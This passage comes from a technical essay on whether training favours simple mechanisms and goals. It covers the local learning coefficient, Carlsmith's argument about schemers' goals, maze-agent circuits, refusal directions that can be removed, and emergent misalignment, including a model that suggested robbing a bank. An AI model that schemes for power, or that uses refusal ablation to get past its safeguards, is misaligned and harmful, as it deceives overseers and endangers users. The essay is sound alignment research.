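With e = 0.1, each additional pinned parameter makes the mechanism ten times rarer, so one that pins 20 parameters is 10 billion times rarer than one that pins 10. If training picked at random from all the weight settings that fit the data, it would overwhelmingly favour mechanisms with few pinned parameters. This is the best justification for treating a component count as a measure of simplicity, provided every component pins about the same number of parameters.

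The precision each parameter needs matters as much as the number of parameters. Ten parameters with windows of 0.001 give a share of 10⁻³⁰, while 20 parameters with windows of 0.1 give 10⁻²⁰, so the mechanism with twice as many parameters is more common.

The derivation also fails when parameters can compensate for each other. Suppose a signal passes through two weights, u and v, and the mechanism works only if their product is close to 1. Doubling u and halving v changes nothing, so equally good settings lie along a curve, called a flat direction. The mechanism uses two parameters but constrains only their product, so its share shrinks roughly in proportion to e instead of e². Redundancy has a similar effect. If a mechanism adds together the outputs of 100 copies of a part and only the total matters, it constrains only one quantity. Counting parts would make it 100 times as complex as a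 single copy, though it may be no rarer.

### A measure that counts no parts

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this volume directly. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, define it using the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks,

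V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1)

where λ is the LLC, and c and m are constants for that solution. A large λ means that the volume shrinks quickly, so few nearby settings work almost as well.

If k parameters each matter separately, an error of e in them typically raises the loss by about e². Setting ε = e² turns the earlier share eᵏ into ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. Flat directions lower the value, as these losses with two parameters show:

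| Loss near the solution | λ |
|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 |
| u² + v⁴ | 3/4 |
| u², with v free | 1/2 |
| u²v² | 1/2 |

All four have two parameters, but λ equals half the number of parameters only in the first. Twice the LLC is therefore an effective number of pinned parameters, and it needn't be a whole number.

The theory says how strongly a low LLC is preferred. In Bayesian statistics, which weighs every parameter setting by how well it fits the data, the cost of a solution with n training examples is approximately

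cost = n × training loss + λ × log n

In Bayesian inference, if two solutions fit n training examples equally well and one has an LLC lower by 1, that solution is about n times as probable, so 1,000 times with 1,000 examples. A solution with a higher LLC can still be more probable if it fits the data better. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, however, and Cullen and colleagues use the LLC only to rank solutions, not to predict when a network will move from one to another.

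### The coefficient on modular addition

Cullen and colleagues measured the LLC while two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden neurons learned addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, the LLC rose to a peak while the networks still failed on new examples, then fell as they learned the general rule. The researchers computed it from the training data alone, so it detected a change that training accuracy didn't show.

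Their formulas for the LLC give weaker support than the measurements do. For K hidden neurons and numbers modulo p, the general solution should have

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

which is 80,896 for this network. The formula for the memorising solution gives at most pK/2, or 27,136. That would make memorising the simpler solution, the opposite of what the measurements suggest. The two values aren't really comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and leaves out its weights. The general solution could also have a lower LLC than its formula gives if it uses fewer distinct neurons than the network has.

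Analysts can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) without choosing units, an ablation or a corrupted input, but they still have to choose settings for the estimator. Researchers usually estimate the LLC by taking a random walk through the weights near the trained solution and recording how much the loss rises. In their grokking experiment, Bereska and colleagues searched a grid of 25 combinations of settings for stable ones, then took 500 samples from two such walks.

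Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew roughly in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, even though networks of every width learned to add correctly. The LLC can therefore be used to tell whether a network's solution became simpler during training, but using it to compare the complexity of different rules requires networks of the same architecture and width.

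## From the size of a behaviour to the size of a goal

In modular addition, researchers know the candidate solutions and can check which one a network has learned. Some arguments about advanced AI concern a harder case, where several goals could earn the same reward in training and the network ends up with one of them. If training favours small mechanisms, the size of each goal's mechanism might help predict which goal the network learns. Researchers have counted parts of several goal-like mechanisms, but the counts cover different things and leave a lot out.

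### Do simple goals have an advantage?

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider networks that search for actions scoring well on an internal objective. Training selects these networks by their behaviour, so the internal objective can differ from the one developers reward. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward, and they behave differently only when a door is another colour or something else is red.

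Many unintended objectives fit the training data, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that several of them will usually be simpler than any version of the intended one. They measure simplicity by description length. Human evolution is one of their examples. To care directly about spreading their genes, early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA, which they couldn't observe. Caring about food and pain takes a much shorter description because both relate directly to sensory input.

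Developers could add training situations that distinguish the intended objective from every simpler alternative, but the number of alternatives grows quickly with the length of the intended objective. If the intended objective takes n bits to state, up to 2ⁿ − 1 alternatives are shorter, which is 1,023 for 10 bits and more than a million for 20.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a related argument about schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Many long-term goals could motivate this, such as making paperclips or making staples, so training could settle on whichever is simplest. Carlsmith distinguishes re-writing simplicity, which depends on how long the algorithm would be if written in a language such as Python, from parameter simplicity, which depends on how many parameters the network uses to encode it. Carlsmith mostly uses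 parameter simplicity, which doesn't depend on a choice of programming language. It also gives a reason to expect training to favour simplicity, because a network that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for earning reward.

Neither text counts components, and a component count could favour different networks than description length does. A search procedure can be short to describe but take many steps to run, and each step needs gates when the procedure is written as a circuit. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem never performs this kind of search. If they are right, preferring small circuits would work against networks with internal objectives, even though preferring short descriptions would favour them.

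### The pointer argument

A capable network has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is. Its goal could therefore be a short pointer to a concept it already has, in which case a simple goal saves very little. Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of the saving for a model with a trillion parameters:

- Suppose the model uses at most 1 percent of its parameters to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each then takes about a million parameters at most, so leaving one out saves a millionth of the model.
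- If the model has to store the concept anyway, only the pointer matters. Fifty bits are enough to label each of 2⁵⁰ concepts. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

Defenders of the simplicity argument can reply that some pointers may be shorter. In Carlsmith's illustration, the model keeps its concepts in a numbered database. The intended goal is at location 12,634, and some goal that would motivate scheming is at a location between 1 and 100. The first number has 14 binary digits and the second at most 7, so the schemer's pointer is at least 7 bits shorter. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small. A schemer also has to reason about when to act on its goal, which could take more parameters than the shorter pointer saves.

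Whether 7 bits is a small advantage depends on why training favours simplicity. If it favours simple goals because they free up parameters, saving 7 out of a trillion makes no difference. But if training resembles a random choice among the weight settings that fit the data, each additional bit halves a goal's share of those settings, so a pointer 7 bits longer would make a goal 128 times rarer, however large the network is. Carlsmith discusses both reasons for a simplicity bias, and the pointer argument is a much stronger objection to the first than to the second. Training could still overcome the 128-fold difference in a few steps if each step halved the set of candidate goals, but only if something other than simplicity favoured the rarer goal.

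Carlsmith also doubts that networks keep their goals in a separate place. An animal rights advocate might take a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Compassion would probably make this person worse at the job than someone who enjoys the work, because it affects attention and habits as well as aims. If a network's goals and skills mix in this way, no separate part holds the goal, and an analyst can't measure the size of one.

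### Why a goal is harder to count than a behaviour

An analyst can test a behaviour on a set of prompts, but has to infer a goal from choices across many situations. In mazes where every door is red, a circuit can reproduce everything the agent does without showing whether the agent seeks doors or red things. The test set has to include situations where the two goals lead to different actions, and one circuit has to work in all of them. Circuits for one version of a task often fail on another, so this requirement is hard to meet.

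If a goal is a pointer into the network's world model, its size could range from a few connections to most of the network, depending on whether the analyst counts the world model too. A new pointer between existing parts might add edges to the graph but no nodes, so the goal would have a size of zero by node count.

An experimenter can sometimes control a behaviour by changing one feature or one direction in the residual stream, even when the mechanism that produces the behaviour is much larger. Similarly, a light switch controls a lamp, but the lamp also needs a bulb, wiring and a power supply. Researchers who steer a network's goals usually find this kind of control, which can be very small, so its size does not measure the size of the whole mechanism.

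### Marginal size

Two goals may share most of their machinery, which raises the earlier problem of how to charge for shared parts. The rule that suits predictions about training counts only what a goal adds:

marginal size of A = the number of A's components that the network doesn't already have

In an invented example, goal A uses 120 components, goal B uses 130, and the two goals share 100. A network with both goals would need 150 components.

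| What the network already has | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | 130 |
| The 100 shared components | 20 | 30 |
| All of B | 20 | 0 |
| All of A | 0 | 30 |
| The shared components and 25 of B's other 30 | 20 | 5 |

B is about 8 percent larger than A if the network starts with nothing, and 50 percent larger if the network already has the shared components. The absolute difference is 10 components in both cases, because the shared ones cancel out. In the last row, the network has already learned most of B's own components for some other purpose, so adding B takes fewer new components than adding A.

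The baseline is whatever the network already had when it began to acquire the goal. Finding it requires copies of the network saved during training, because the finished network contains no record of the order in which it learned its parts.

### Agents that move towards a target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned two rival goals. During training, a piece of cheese was always in the top-right region of the maze, so heading for the cheese or the top-right corner led to much the same place. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71 percent of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the fork between the routes to the cheese, predicted its choice with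 82 percent accuracy.

The network processes the maze in channels, which are grids of activations laid out like a map. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese. Mini and colleagues found them by eye, then tested them by replacing their activations with those from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, this changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place.

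Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards a chosen part of the maze, but it gave only partial control. On a measure of how readily the agent goes to a chosen square in small mazes, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 cheese-tracking channels scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the count of 11 leaves out. The count also excludes the parts of the network that find a way around the walls.

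Mini and colleagues found a vector that made the agent go to the corner more often when they added it, but they did not count the channels that track the corner. The corner goal might need fewer tracking channels than the cheese goal, because the corner's position varies less. Without a count for both goals, we can't tell whether the goal the agent pursues more often has the smaller mechanism.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) labelled every channel in the three recurrent layers of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares.

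| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future paths of the boxes and the agent | 59 |
| The next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unclear | 21 |

The network plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and it shortens a path that runs into an obstacle. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels erased doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

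It is unclear how many of the 96 channels belong to the goal of getting boxes onto targets. The 59 path channels hold the plan, but an agent with another goal would also need to plan. The 8 position channels are more closely tied to the goal, but marking where the targets are doesn't make the agent push boxes there. That depends on weights that start paths at the targets, and a channel count doesn't include weights. An agent that pushed boxes onto another kind of square might use the same planning channels but start paths at those squares, as the pointer argument suggests.

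The count doesn't measure how far ahead the agent can plan, either. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level with the same 96 channels, though it had trained on 10-by-10 boards.

### One direction for refusal

Refusing harmful requests is a disposition, not a goal, but researchers have studied both how to control it and the mechanism behind it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in the residual stream that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga.

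Two studies counted the parts that produce this direction and the parts it affects. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the attention and MLP blocks that write the direction into the residual stream. In four models, intervening on 10 to 13 blocks, or 28 to 48 percent of the earlier components, reproduced 88 to 101 percent of the effect of intervening on the whole stream. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how a refusal vector affects later layers and the answer. Both studies included the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

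| Part of refusal in Gemma 2 2B | Count |
|---|---|
| Directions that control it | 1 |
| Blocks that write the direction | 13 |
| Neurons and attention heads in those blocks | 73,728 neurons and 40 heads |
| Later edges that carry its effect | about 900 of 8,790 |

Refusal thus has a size of 1, 13, 900 or more than 70,000 in the same model. None of these counts covers the whole mechanism. The 900 edges reproduce 85 percent of the vector's effect, but they begin at the layer where the researchers add the vector, so they leave out how the model recognises a harmful request. A greedy search found the sufficient set of 13 blocks, and a smaller one may exist. In two of the other three models, the blocks outside the selected set also had some effect on refusal, which suggests that those models write the direction redundantly.

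At the same 85 percent faithfulness, the later circuit had about 13,500 edges in Llama 3.2 3B and 16,100 in Qwen 3 8B. A single direction controls the behaviour in every model, but the size of the mechanism behind it varies 18-fold.

Different vectors can also act through the same mechanism. Cheng and colleagues obtained refusal vectors in three ways. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet their circuits shared roughly 90 percent of their edges, and a circuit found with one vector worked with the others.

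*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to write hate speech or to answer a question that is too vague. Strengthening any of them made the models refuse almost everything, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they worded the refusal. Removing the direction for safety refusals was more selective, since the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities.

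Joad and colleagues used SAEs and found a small core of features common to all kinds of refusal, and a longer tail of features specific to one or a few kinds. This resembles the marginal size example, because a model that already has the core would need only the specific features to learn another kind of refusal. The number of features they used for steering doesn't measure size, though, because they chose to keep the top ten for each kind.

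Refusal also depends on parts of the model that are unrelated to the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) examines a compliant persona that suppresses refusal. It reports cosine similarities between the persona and refusal directions of only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, so the persona can't work simply by cancelling the refusal direction. An analyst has to decide whether the persona belongs to the refusal mechanism. In models that reason in writing before they answer, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that refusal is jointly determined by the residual stream and the written reasoning, which isn't a component of the network.

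### Features for a misaligned persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a change that looks more like acquiring a new goal. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to give incorrect advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, one such model suggested robbing a bank.

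To find out what had changed, the OpenAI team used an SAE with 2.1 million features at the model's middle layer. They picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most on 44 test prompts, then strengthened each one in the original model. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly without making the answers incoherent. Strengthening them made the original model misaligned, and weakening them made the misaligned models behave better. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature.

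The ten features are those at one layer that work well for controlling the model's behaviour and that passed filters the researchers chose. The count doesn't include other layers, the parts of the model that activate these features or the parts that turn them into bad advice.

The experiment gives the pointer argument some support. The SAE learned its features from text used in GPT-4o's original training, so the persona features were probably available before the bad advice. Reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer, also produced broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that misalignment may be easy to specify because the model already represents it. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. The marginal size of the change could therefore be small even though it affects answers on many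 subjects. But a small number of examples doesn't prove that few components changed, since each training step can adjust every weight.

A model with a known hidden objective, such as the one Anthropic trained in 2025, would allow a more direct test. Researchers could compare such a model with a copy trained the same way except for the objective, then look for the smallest set of components that transfers the objective when moved into the copy. The size of that set would be an upper bound on the objective's marginal size, measured against a clear baseline.

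### Has anyone ranked rival goals by size?

A brief literature search found no study that ranks rival goals by circuit size or feature count. The closest match, *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), ranks 10,000 features of an image network by complexity. Simpler features had more influence on the network's decisions, as a simplicity bias would predict. But the most important features also became simpler during training, and the network came to compute them in earlier layers. If goals behave the same way, a goal's mechanism could be small because the network relies on it, rather than the network relying on it because it is small. Counts from a finished network couldn't distinguish these explanations.

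The maze agents would be a good place to run the missing comparison. The agent that Mini and colleagues studied is one of 15 that share an architecture but trained with cheese in regions of different sizes, from the corner square alone to 15 by 15 squares. When the region is small, reward barely distinguishes cheese from corner, so any preference for simple goals should have the most influence on those agents. Researchers could find the smallest circuit for each goal at the same error, count the parts that the other goal doesn't use, and repeat this on copies of the agent saved during training. A weight-sparse version of the agent, bridged to the original as OpenAI did with language models, might make the parts easier to count. If circuit size predicts goals, then when the cheese is far from the corner, a trained agent should usually pursue whichever goal had fewer parts of its own early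 in training.
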